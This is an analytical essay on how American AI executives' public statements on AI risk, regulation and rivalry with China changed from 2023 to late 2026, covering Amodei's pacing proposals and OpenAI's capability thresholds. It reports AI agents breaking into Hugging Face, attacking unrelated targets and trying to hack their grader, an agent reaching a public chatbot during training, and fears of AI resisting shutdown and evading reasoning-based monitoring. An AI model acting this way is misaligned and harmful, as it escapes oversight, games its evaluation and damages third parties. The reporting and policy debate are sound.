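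Rivalry was already a theme in 2023, but it had become much more prominent by 2025. Altman told senators in 2023 that American leadership was critical. In his written statement for that hearing, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), he looked forward to helping the United States stay "in the lead on AI". But he raised competition with China as a drawback of regulation only when Senator Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with a new agency. In 2025 he told Congress that the future could be "almost unimaginably bright" only if American-led AI prevailed over authoritarian AI. Neither year's written statement contains the word "China", so counting the word would not show the change.

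The best-known remark of the 2025 hearing was Altman's answer to a leading question from Cruz, who asked how harmful it would be to follow the European Union and create "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous." He explained this mostly in terms of competition, saying that AI depends on computing power, algorithms and data, and that rules holding back American companies on any of these would lead people to use better products from somewhere else. He also told another senator that OpenAI had an in-joke about announcing great new products that were not available in the EU.

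On a sympathetic reading, Altman was rejecting an extreme version of regulation that nobody in the room supported. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, made roughly this point when he said that no one on his side was proposing European-style approval. Schatz then asked whether self-regulation was enough. "No, I think some policy is good," Altman answered, but he added that he had become more afraid of policy going too far as he learned more about how the world works. He also agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar that regulation should depend on risk, and he called outside testers a critical part of OpenAI's process.

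This defense is only partly convincing, because Altman's own 2023 proposal was a form of prior approval. He had asked for "specific tests that a model has to pass before it can be deployed" and an agency that could revoke a developer's license. He had reserved these measures for systems approaching AGI, and in 2025 he thought AGI was less than four years away, so by his earlier reasoning the case for licensing had become stronger. He could have told Cruz and Schatz that approval would be disastrous for ordinary AI products but sensible for the few most powerful models, but he made no such exception.

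He was also more reluctant than the other witnesses to support weaker measures. Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology needed to set standards for AI. The heads of the chip designer AMD and the cloud computing company CoreWeave said yes, as did Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

The two hearings had different subjects, and witnesses mostly answer the questions they get. Goldman (2025) noted in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations* that the second hearing was entirely about geopolitical competition. But senators had also talked about a race in 2023. Blumenthal warned that America's adversaries were moving ahead, and Cory Booker said that nobody would pause because "this thing is a race". Altman could have made rivalry his main theme then too, but he did not.

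Written testimony is a better test because the witness chooses what goes into it. In 2023 Altman called regulation "essential" and wrote at length about safety tests, children, disinformation and cybersecurity. He also asked lawmakers to consider how licensing could work internationally. In 2025 he did not ask for regulation. He gave safety one short paragraph, where he wrote that OpenAI tested its models relentlessly and led the industry in transparency. He wrote much more about data centers and forecasts of progress.

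The phrase "from extinction warnings" does not quite fit these two appearances, because Altman did not use the word "extinction" in either written statement. He signed an extinction warning in 2023, but he asked Congress that year for a licensing agency, a request he had dropped by 2025.

### Essays about abundance, submissions about China

Altman and Amodei each published a hopeful essay about AI in autumn 2024. In *The Intelligence Age*, Altman wrote that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days", and he foresaw people fixing the climate, founding a colony in space and discovering all of physics. He conceded that the effects would not be entirely positive, but the harm he discussed most was disruption to jobs. He also worried that if people didn't build enough chips and energy capacity, AI would become a scarce resource that countries fought over and that mainly served the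 rich.

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published that October, was just as ambitious. He predicted that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years, and thought such AI could arrive as early as 2026. But he began by explaining why Anthropic usually talked about risks. He saw them as the only obstacle to a fundamentally good future, and thought most people underestimated both how good and how bad AI could be. The essay describes what might happen if those risks are avoided, so it is weak evidence that he had stopped worrying about them.

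Amodei's essay about curing diseases and ending poverty also included a strategy for winning a contest between political systems. He proposed that a coalition of democracies secure the supply of chips, build AI quickly and limit its adversaries' access to both. The coalition could then threaten other countries with its military advantage and offer them a share of AI's benefits, until they found it better to join than to compete.

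Altman had made a similar argument in July 2024, in a *Washington Post* article called *Who Will Control the Future of AI?* He wrote that the world faced a choice between an AI future led by the United States and its allies and an authoritarian one. He first proposed better security, more infrastructure and a clear export policy. He still mentioned a body like the IAEA, but now as one possible model among several.

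In late January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, Amodei published *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He disputed the view, held by many investors, that R1 proved Chinese companies could match American ones for a fraction of the money. He wrote that the cost of reaching any given level of ability had been falling steadily, and that DeepSeek's results were roughly in line with that trend. He argued that companies would spend the savings on better models, so the total number of chips would remain decisive.

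He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips. If China could obtain the chips, it and the United States would both have such systems, and China might direct more of its talent and money to military uses. If it could not, the United States and its allies might gain a lasting lead. He said he did not regard DeepSeek's researchers as adversaries, but the chief danger in his essay is a Chinese government with powerful AI, rather than AI itself as in the 2023 statement.

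In March 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic answered a request from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for advice on the AI Action Plan. Both stressed competition with China and supported export controls, but they asked for different domestic policies. OpenAI wanted relief from the growing number of state AI laws in exchange for a voluntary partnership between companies and the federal government. It also wanted the legal right to train on copyrighted material, arguing that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers had unrestricted access to data and American ones did not. Anthropic asked the government to build up its ability to test powerful models, American and foreign, for threats to national security.

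OpenAI and Anthropic both cited the rivalry with China but drew opposite conclusions about oversight. OpenAI argued against certain rules on the grounds that China was close behind the United States. Anthropic thought the government should look inside the models because AI would soon be powerful enough to matter in a war.

Altman's next long essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, had a different emphasis from his Senate testimony a month earlier and did not discuss China. He declared that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. He repeated some of the forecasts he had given the senators, that AI would produce new scientific insights in 2026 and robots would do useful physical work in 2027. But he also argued that society should first solve alignment, the problem of making AI reliably act on what people really want over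 the long term. Society should then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, he wrote, so that no person, company or country had too much of it.

Zuckerberg also did not mention China in *Personal Superintelligence*, a short letter he published on July 30, 2025. He wrote that Meta had begun to see its systems improving themselves, slowly but undeniably, and that superintelligence was "now in sight". He said others in the industry wanted to automate all valuable work centrally and leave humanity living on handouts, while Meta would give everyone a personal superintelligence to pursue their own goals. He acknowledged that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it open-sourced.

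American leaders sometimes took the abundance and race themes to different audiences. Altman and Zuckerberg left China out of their mid-2025 essays, while OpenAI's submission to the White House mentioned it repeatedly. This only partly fits the strategic-speech reading, because Altman had already presented the race theme to general readers in his *Washington Post* article, and Amodei described his strategy for defeating authoritarian rivals in a public essay.

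### Specialized labs and large technology firms

The common account may describe only a few companies rather than the whole industry. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind began as laboratories whose founders thought AGI was possible and could be extremely dangerous. Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia were established businesses that sold other products, and their leaders had mostly treated AI as a powerful but ordinary new technology. In 2017 Zuckerberg called people who promoted AI doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible". In June 2025 Huang told reporters that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI.

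This split was visible at the 2023 hearing. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, testified that "AI is just a tool". She wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, such as in elections or hiring, rather than the underlying technology. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether the country needed a new agency, Altman was enthusiastic, but Montgomery said she didn't think so. When Booker questioned her later, she accepted that one might be useful in future. A company like IBM had no extinction warning to abandon in 2025 and had already publicly favored light regulation.

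The objection is right about warnings but less convincing about regulation, because Microsoft also changed its position. In *Governing AI*, a May 2023 policy paper, Smith proposed that the government license the most capable models. Two years later, sitting beside Altman, he agreed with Altman's answer to Cruz and warned that "pre-approval requirements" would slow innovation. Nadella had not warned of extinction, but his company had supported roughly the same policy as OpenAI and, like OpenAI, later moved away from it.

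People also brought ideas from start-ups to large technology firms. Suleyman signed the extinction statement as the head of a start-up, then joined Microsoft in March 2024 to run its consumer AI division. Scott was already at Microsoft when he signed. By 2025, a large technology firm could therefore have a chief executive who talked about products and a head of AI who had publicly ranked the risk from AI alongside nuclear war.

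The split affects any comparison with China. Altman runs a specialized laboratory and Eddie Wu runs a large internet group, so some of the difference between them would remain if both were American. Wu has more in common with Zuckerberg or Nadella, who also have to fit AI into a large existing business. Liang is easier to compare with Altman or Amodei.

### Leaders who kept warning

A second objection is that several of those who warned in 2023 never stopped. In February 2025, Amodei called the international AI summit in Paris a missed opportunity and urged governments to pay more attention to the technology's risks. In June he wrote in the *New York Times* against a proposal in Congress for a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. In September he put the chance that things would go "really, really badly" at 25 percent.

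Amodei saw no contradiction between warning about AI and racing China to build it. He gave his reasons in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, his April 2025 essay about learning to see how AI models reach their decisions. He feared this research might take longer than building the dangerous systems. If democracies had a clear lead over China, they could use part of it to slow down and finish the research. Without a lead, he thought, they would have to keep building and hope the research finished in time. He therefore saw export controls as a safety policy as well as a way to beat China.

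The argument holds if the leader is willing to use up some of its lead when the time comes, and if trying to gain that lead doesn't make the rival go faster. Amodei could promise the first only for his own company, which would still be competing with the other American laboratories. An announced plan to win permanent superiority also gives China an obvious reason to hurry. A critic might add that the argument suits a company that wants both a reputation for caution and permission to build.

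Hassabis also combined these themes. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to use AI for weapons. He and a colleague explained the change in a blog post, writing that democracies should lead in AI development. Yet he still said in interviews that AGI carried serious risks and that countries needed to cooperate on safety. Musk founded xAI in 2023, within months of calling for a pause. In 2024 he still put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 10 to 20 percent, while building one of the world's largest data centers.

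Even Altman had not stopped talking about AI's dangers. In July 2025, ten weeks after telling senators about "new risk areas", he told a Federal Reserve conference in Washington that three things frightened him. An enemy might get superintelligence first and use it to attack, people might lose control of an AI that resisted being switched off, or society might come to rely on AI so heavily that people gradually handed their decisions over to it.

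These examples weaken the claim that American warnings stopped in 2024 and 2025. Amodei, Hassabis and Musk kept giving them, and Altman gave them in some places but not others. That removes part of the difficulty for the different-stages reading, but Altman still sounded less worried before Congress in 2025 than he had in 2023, even though OpenAI's models were much better by then.

### The election, DeepSeek and the search for capital

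Three changes in the companies' circumstances could explain the new emphasis. Trump won the presidential election in November 2024 and revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, January 20, 2025. DeepSeek released R1 the same day, which made Chinese competition look much closer. Throughout the period, the leading laboratories also needed far more money.

The 2024 election changed which arguments would succeed in Washington. In 2023 Altman faced senators from both parties who regretted failing to regulate social media and did not want to repeat the mistake with AI. In 2025 Cruz opened the hearing by attacking Biden's order for casting AI as dangerous, and he called companies that had supported such policies foolish. A witness who proposed a licensing agency would have been asking the chairman for something he had just denounced.

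DeepSeek's R1 gave American leaders a concrete example of the race with China. In its March submission, OpenAI described DeepSeek as state-controlled and cited it as evidence that the American lead was narrow. When Senator Ted Budd asked in May about the appeal of free Chinese models, Altman said OpenAI would release its own open model that summer because "we want people to build on the US stack".

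But the shift began before both Trump's election and the release of DeepSeek's R1. Altman's *Washington Post* article appeared in July 2024. In August OpenAI opposed SB 1047, the California safety-testing bill, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. Altman's hopeful essay followed in September, and Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies in October. Trump's victory and DeepSeek's success probably led American leaders to stress the new themes more, and also made it easier for OpenAI to stop asking for federal licensing.

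The search for capital fits the timing better, because it began earlier. In 2023 Altman told the Senate that OpenAI capped its investors' profits and that a nonprofit controlled the company. He also said that, because chips were scarce, "the less people use our products, the better". Two years later ChatGPT had more than 500 million weekly users, and OpenAI was planning to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Altman told Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester that this structure would let the company raise the money it needed. In January he had joined Trump to announce Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centers.

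In his 2025 testimony, Altman gave a short economic argument for spending on that scale. He wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Each equal gain in intelligence therefore multiplies the resources needed, so if one step takes ten times the resources, two steps take a hundred times. Altman added that the social and economic value of steady gains in intelligence is "super-exponential", so it grows even faster than the cost. If he is right, each larger investment is more worthwhile than the last, and the rising cost is not a reason to stop investing.

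He called the first relationship extremely precise, but said only that OpenAI believed the second. The case for spending depends on the second relationship and on the future being very good, so a company that needs hundreds of billions of dollars has a strong reason to emphasize abundance. Investors may tolerate a warning that AI could go wrong, but a revocable government license directly puts their money at risk.

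OpenAI's staff had changed too. Goldman reported that by the summer of 2024 half of the employees who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left, including Sutskever, who had helped write *Governance of superintelligence*. Nearly a fifth of the company now worked in sales. Some of the change in OpenAI's message may have happened because many of the people most worried about superintelligence had left, rather than because anyone had changed their mind.

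But money cannot be the whole explanation, because Anthropic needed it too. The company announced in September 2025 that it had raised $13 billion, and Amodei gave his 25 percent estimate later that month.

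## The return of warnings among American leaders in 2026

In May 2025, Altman told senators that he wanted regulation "that does not slow us down". In September 2026, he wrote that a slower pace would be well worth it. Amodei had never stopped warning about AI, but he also changed his mind about speed. By the end of November 2026, he wanted Congress to limit how quickly companies may use AI to improve AI. The account of a one-way American shift from extinction warnings to talk of abundance and rivalry is therefore partly wrong for 2026. It is still partly right because both men kept building more powerful models and supported new laws to keep advanced technology from China.

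### Danger and rivalry before the summer

*The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) described the arrival of powerful AI as a turbulent and inevitable "rite of passage". Amodei published the essay in January as a counterpart to *Machines of Loving Grace*, this time about the risks. He wrote that "humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power" and doubted that its political and social systems were mature enough to use it.

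But he also warned against "doomerism", by which he meant both believing that doom is certain and thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. He thought that some of the least sensible people had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, that they had called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them, and that a backlash had been inevitable.

Amodei's January essay also continued to describe a rivalry with authoritarian states. The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agreed with him about export controls but disliked his "aggressively adversarial framing". thezvi also thought Amodei had effectively reaffirmed his commitment to racing, on the grounds that others would go ahead regardless. Quartz, more cynically, read the essay partly as a positioning statement by a company with a product to sell. The two criticisms are compatible, since Amodei could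 be sincere in his warning and also benefit from it commercially.

In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* presented previously unpublished company data on how much AI was speeding up AI development. The company wrote that it had not reached recursive self-improvement and that doing so was not inevitable, but that it "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". It also suggested a global mechanism for slowing or even pausing development, loosely modeled on nuclear arms control. Scientific American reported that this would require all the leading laboratories to take part and show credibly that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine he didn't think the call was genuine, because Amodei's essays suggested that he wanted to keep going at full speed.

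In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published on June 10, Amodei complained that AI was moving much faster than political institutions. *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* (Turan, 2026) reported that he now considered transparency rules inadequate and wanted a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Developers would have to submit their most powerful models for technical tests, and the government could block or reverse the release of any that failed.

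This was close to what Altman had asked the Senate for in 2023. But the power to block applied to the release of models, so a company could comply and still use an unreleased model to build the next one. By September Amodei saw this internal work as a main source of danger.

### The September essay

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the incident was one of two developments that had changed his mind. He described a swarm of agents that acted like a "fanatically devoted collective", attacking targets unrelated to their task, sacrificing themselves for the group and trying to hack the system that was grading them. The damage was minimal, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked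 computers. He said less severe incidents had occurred at other companies, including his own.

His other reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the start of the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. This claim has some outside support. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article about Amodei's proposals, relays a November finding by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and estimated that perhaps 80 percent of the speedup came from AI doing AI research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so the public cannot properly check the estimate.

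Amodei's conclusion, published on September 12, was that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every leading company would give a team of outsiders lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they could check how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. As 24 Chasa's *Шефът на "Антропик* reports, he wanted evaluators to be free to publish their main findings without editorial control by the company.
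2. **Democratic coordination.** Leading companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some such agreements could break competition law, so governments would have to help.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance could be verified. According to 24 Chasa, the possibilities ranged from bans on plainly dangerous uses, through joint testing and a limit on the speed of self-improvement, to a broad slowdown or pause. Amodei thought a broad slowdown or pause was unlikely any time soon.

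He expected to use the extra time to study the models. He wrote that a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, because the models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment would have been like trying to learn human psychology from "experiments on bacteria". The models of 2026 were powerful enough for researchers to learn from them what goes wrong and how to fix it, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

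This is good evidence for the different-stages reading, in which developers become frightened by what their own systems do, because both of Amodei's reasons concern recent events inside laboratories. His argument also helps explain the timing of American warnings, since a person could believe in the danger in 2023 and still see no point in slowing down until 2026. It doesn't explain why Altman sounded less worried to Congress in 2025 than he had two years before.

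### The other chief executives

Altman soon replied that he agreed and that OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators too. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him saying that pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI in recent weeks.

Altman gave a fuller answer on September 14. According to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he described two ways AI could go catastrophically wrong. Humanity could lose control of the future to AI, or one person, company or country could gain too much power through it. He wrote that companies' older safety policies had focused on finished models and that attention should now shift to how companies develop them. OpenAI had begun writing a "safety case", an explicit argument that a step is safe, before large training runs that it expected to make a model much more capable.

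Altman also insisted that pacing did not mean stopping and that progress would remain rapid. But he accepted that pacing meant going more slowly than OpenAI could, and wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". In 2025, competitive pressure had been his main argument against strict regulation. Like Amodei, he thought companies could start work on shared standards without waiting for new laws. He saw international coordination as the clearest case for government help.

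Nadella, who had not signed the 2023 extinction statement, welcomed "deliberate pacing". Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Hassabis also expressed support. But Google kept releasing models quickly. Freedom Bunker counts four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18.

Musk first replied "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he then said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not achieve most of what Amodei wanted, because a developer can still use an unreleased model to help build a stronger one, and this was the process that worried him.

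Zuckerberg objected to joint action. Freedom Bunker reports that he told the laboratories to police themselves, without asking anyone's permission or forming a cartel. In November, Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI development, wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree On Development* describes this as Meta joining the safety call. But Wang asked for urgent progress on safety and security, which any company can work on alone, so his warning doesn't contradict Zuckerberg's objection to a cartel.

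Most of the leading American chief executives accepted the word "pacing" but agreed on less of the substance. Altman and Amodei accepted evaluators. Musk doubted that research would slow at all, and Zuckerberg rejected the coordination that two of Amodei's three steps required.

### Two proposals on November 30

Amodei and Altman both returned to the subject on November 30, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's launch. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible American law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and a rule tying the pace of AI to progress in safety.

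The first three elements extend ideas he had already proposed, mainly by having risk assessments cover training and internal use as well as release. Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would run the mandatory tests. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) says the tests would focus on biological and cyber threats, loss of control and national security, and that the regulator could ban the release of a model that was too dangerous. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) explains that the fifth element would also let the authorities block training when a model's abilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

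Under the speed limit, a company that trained a model advancing the frontier would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models, and an agency could extend the wait. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei compared this to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait would give people time to study each model before it is used to build the next one.

The length of the wait matters because self-improvement could make each generation quicker to build. If, to use invented numbers, the first generation took six months and each later one took half as long as the one before, ten generations would take about a year. With a 90-day wait between generations, they would take more than three years, and with a 14-day wait, about 16 months. The real delay would probably be shorter, because a company could keep using its older models for research during the wait.

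Anthropic's own experiment uses a 14-day wait, with safety research exempt. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was nearly speechless at how short it was. Even if AI needed six more generations to reach a critical level, which he considered optimistic, the waits would total only 84 days. In September he had compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometers per hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He now thought 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50.

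Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published a shorter statement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies could relax these limits as safety techniques improved and human abilities grew. A developer would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

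They favored perplexity as a measure of capability, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, and lower scores are better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is about as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The idea came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had published an essay about it on November 22. He argued that AI could drive fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and that these advances could outpace progress in monitoring and safety.

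Perplexity is a single number that developers already track, but it has serious weaknesses. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's reporting, says Pachocki himself acknowledged that scores are hard to compare between laboratories. The scores also miss improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning, so two models with the same score could differ greatly in ability. OpenAI published its own scores over time, but outsiders cannot verify them because they come from the company's internal code. A score also doesn't show how far a model exceeds human intelligence, which is what OpenAI wants to limit.

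OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor a model. Researchers now do this partly by reading the reasoning that models write out. In Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Brockman explains that this may work less well as advanced models do more of their computation without writing it down. Pachocki suggested that developers might need a successor to this method before they crossed the first threshold. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that he did not specify what the threshold would be, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it.

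| | Amodei | Altman and Brockman |
|---|---|---|
| What sets off a restriction? | The completion of a model that advances the frontier, or abilities that outrun safeguards | A capability threshold, based on perplexity and other tests |
| What must the developer do? | Assess risks, pass tests, and wait 60 to 90 days before using the model to improve its successors | Show that its safeguards are sufficient, starting with the ability to monitor the model |
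| Who enforces the rule? | Government agencies, helped by licensed testers and embedded evaluators | They name no one |
| What is the government's role? | Congress passes a binding law, and regulators can stop training or release | They leave it open |

The proposals address different concerns but could work together, since Amodei's fifth element needs a measure of capability and OpenAI's thresholds need someone to enforce them. A waiting period slows self-improvement even if nobody can measure intelligence well, but it eventually allows every model to proceed unless a regulator intervenes. A threshold could stop development entirely, but only if developers agree on the measurement and keep their commitments.

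La Notizia's *Superintelligenza, OpenAI chiede limiti alle capacità dell'IA* contrasts OpenAI's call for common standards and coordination with Anthropic's call for compulsory regulation. That is accurate for the two texts, but Altman's silence about the government in November is not a rejection of regulation, since he had said in September that OpenAI welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements.

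### How much of 2023 has returned

In 2025 Altman told senators to expect AGI by the end of Trump's term. In the November statement, he and Brockman gave no date and did not mention AGI. Their stated goal is superintelligence that increases people's power over their own lives, and they consider it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

In 2026, Altman and Brockman argued that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. This was a stronger warning about loss of control than Altman had given in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), where he wanted society to solve alignment first and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. If they are right, solving alignment is not enough, and someone has to decide how intelligent AI should be allowed to become. They left that decision to society without saying how society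 would make it.

They named no rival country, but wrote that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems and that developers "must continue to compete commercially and nationally". They wanted progress to continue up to each threshold and to pause there if safeguards were insufficient. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and called on every leading laboratory to make the same commitment.

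Much of this resembles *Governance of superintelligence*, which Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in May 2023. That paper also suggested that developers agree to limit the growth of AI's abilities. But it called for an international agency to inspect the most powerful systems, and Altman asked the Senate in 2023 for a licensing agency. The November statement mentions neither agency. Amodei's proposal, which includes compulsory tests, independent auditors and government power to block a model, is now the closest to what Altman asked the Senate for.

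Self-improvement has become a much more immediate concern. In 2023 Altman wanted to test whether a model could copy itself and escape. By 2026 Amodei was describing AI that already helped to build its successors, and he wanted rules for what laboratories did internally before releasing a model. The change is clearest at Anthropic. Altman and Brockman's statement did not use the term "recursive self-improvement", though Pachocki's essay shows that faster AI research motivated the proposal.

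The race theme persists at both companies. Amodei still rejected a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he called for tighter controls on technology exports to China. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that OpenAI also backed the three export-control bills he endorsed. In 2023 the three OpenAI founders had argued for superintelligence governance without mentioning China.

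In April 2025, Amodei argued that a lead over China would let democracies slow down when they needed to. He is now trying to use some of that lead to slow down. He estimated in the November essay that American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so a six-week delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead.

American leaders also continued to talk about abundance. Amodei opened both pacing essays with the diseases AI might cure. In a separate post on November 30, Altman said he was excited about the next four years but had more reservations than before, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. American leaders kept their arguments from 2024 and 2025 and added a demand for a slower pace.

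### Who gains from the warnings

Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, raising $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. Many people read the September essay as marketing for the sale. On November 30 critics added that Anthropic had missed its schedule and was presenting the delay as moral restraint. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argued that if rules were made for laboratories with large legal teams, the established companies would write them and shut others out.

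David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, made a different objection. He argued that Amodei should not be running Anthropic if he truly believed frontier AI could end humanity. Amodei's answer is that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, and that a careful company can push its competitors to behave better. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi found no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build it safely, or how he would find out if he were wrong.

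The details of Amodei's proposal count somewhat against the charge that he wants to capture the regulator. He wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he would keep companies liable for harm even if they had followed the rules. OpenAI, by contrast, asked the White House in March 2025 for relief from state laws. A company looking mainly for protection would probably want one weak national standard and immunity for those who met it. Le Pogam could still be right that new competitors would find the rules harder to afford.

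The political evidence for the strategic-speech reading is mixed. When Amodei published his September essay, Trump dismissed the idea, saying "whoever wins AI, wins". An executive who wanted to please the White House would have kept quiet. But by November the Democrats had won sweeping victories in the midterms, which made safety legislation more likely and gave the second essay a friendlier audience in Congress.

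Both companies describe what they have given up to be cautious. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost" according to Altman and Brockman. Brockman has also said that the company suspended 25 percent of its production engineering projects during a security drive. Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January. It has also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and plans to move more than 100 others.

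Anthropic's delay is almost certainly real. The company disclosed in its October prospectus that it had postponed pretraining by more than a month, and a false statement to investors there could have had legal consequences. The motive is less clear. Anthropic said in the prospectus that it postponed pretraining to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft, which is a safety measure but also protects the company's most valuable property. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had caused the delay and that he also wanted better alignment.

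OpenAI's pause is harder to interpret as voluntary restraint, because TechCrunch links it to a series of security incidents. In one, an agent reached a public chatbot service during a training task. A company whose safeguards have just failed has good reasons to pause, whatever it believes about superintelligence. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had knowingly developed models without necessary safeguards. Altman and Brockman did not quantify the competitive disadvantage of pausing, so outsiders cannot tell how much the company gave up.

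Both companies kept releasing models. Anthropic introduced Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, and OpenAI announced GPT-6 Sol minutes later. On November 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, its most powerful models so far, though it restricted Mythos to vetted organizations. "We called for pacing, not pausing," Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told CNBC. Amodei has since put further frontier releases on hold until Anthropic gets better at detecting misuse. Smaller-scale research continues during the pretraining delay and, according to UA.News, will make up for some of the lost time.

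Anthropic's share price is a poor measure of what the delay cost. The shares rose on November 30, but they were recovering from a fall the week before, and investors had known about the delay since October.

These sacrifices make it unlikely that the warnings are purely publicity, especially for Anthropic, which moved staff and postponed its next model. But they don't show that either company would accept a delay long enough to lose its position. Embedded evaluators could help outsiders judge, but thezvi reports that the laboratories have not given evaluators the full employee-like access the companies promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

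Some politicians think even a binding speed limit is too weak. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw superintelligence, responded to Amodei by calling for a ban on "AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026). Amodei has promised only that he will extend his delay if he is dissatisfied with Anthropic's progress on safety and security by January. An extension would put Anthropic at a greater disadvantage than the first six weeks did, because its rivals would have had longer to catch up.

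## How Chinese companies came to state AGI and superintelligence goals, 2023–2025

Several Chinese founders named AGI as their goal long before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The hedge fund behind DeepSeek announced in April 2023 that it would work on AGI, a month before Altman first testified to the Senate. Before R1, the large internet groups talked mostly about applications. After R1, Alibaba made AGI its main objective and later added superintelligence, while Baidu and Tencent kept talking about applications. The common account that Chinese firms took up AGI after DeepSeek's success describes Alibaba fairly well but not the start-ups.

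### Applications first

Tencent's founder, Pony Ma, thought AI was very important but saw no reason to hurry. In May 2023, he told an audience that he had first considered AI a once-in-a-decade opportunity for internet companies, but had come to see it as something that happens every few hundred years, like the Industrial Revolution (Li, 2023, *Pony Ma*). The South China Morning Post reported that he also said introducing the light bulb a month earlier "wasn't that important". He thought a solid base of algorithms, computing power and data mattered more, and that finding uses for them mattered most.

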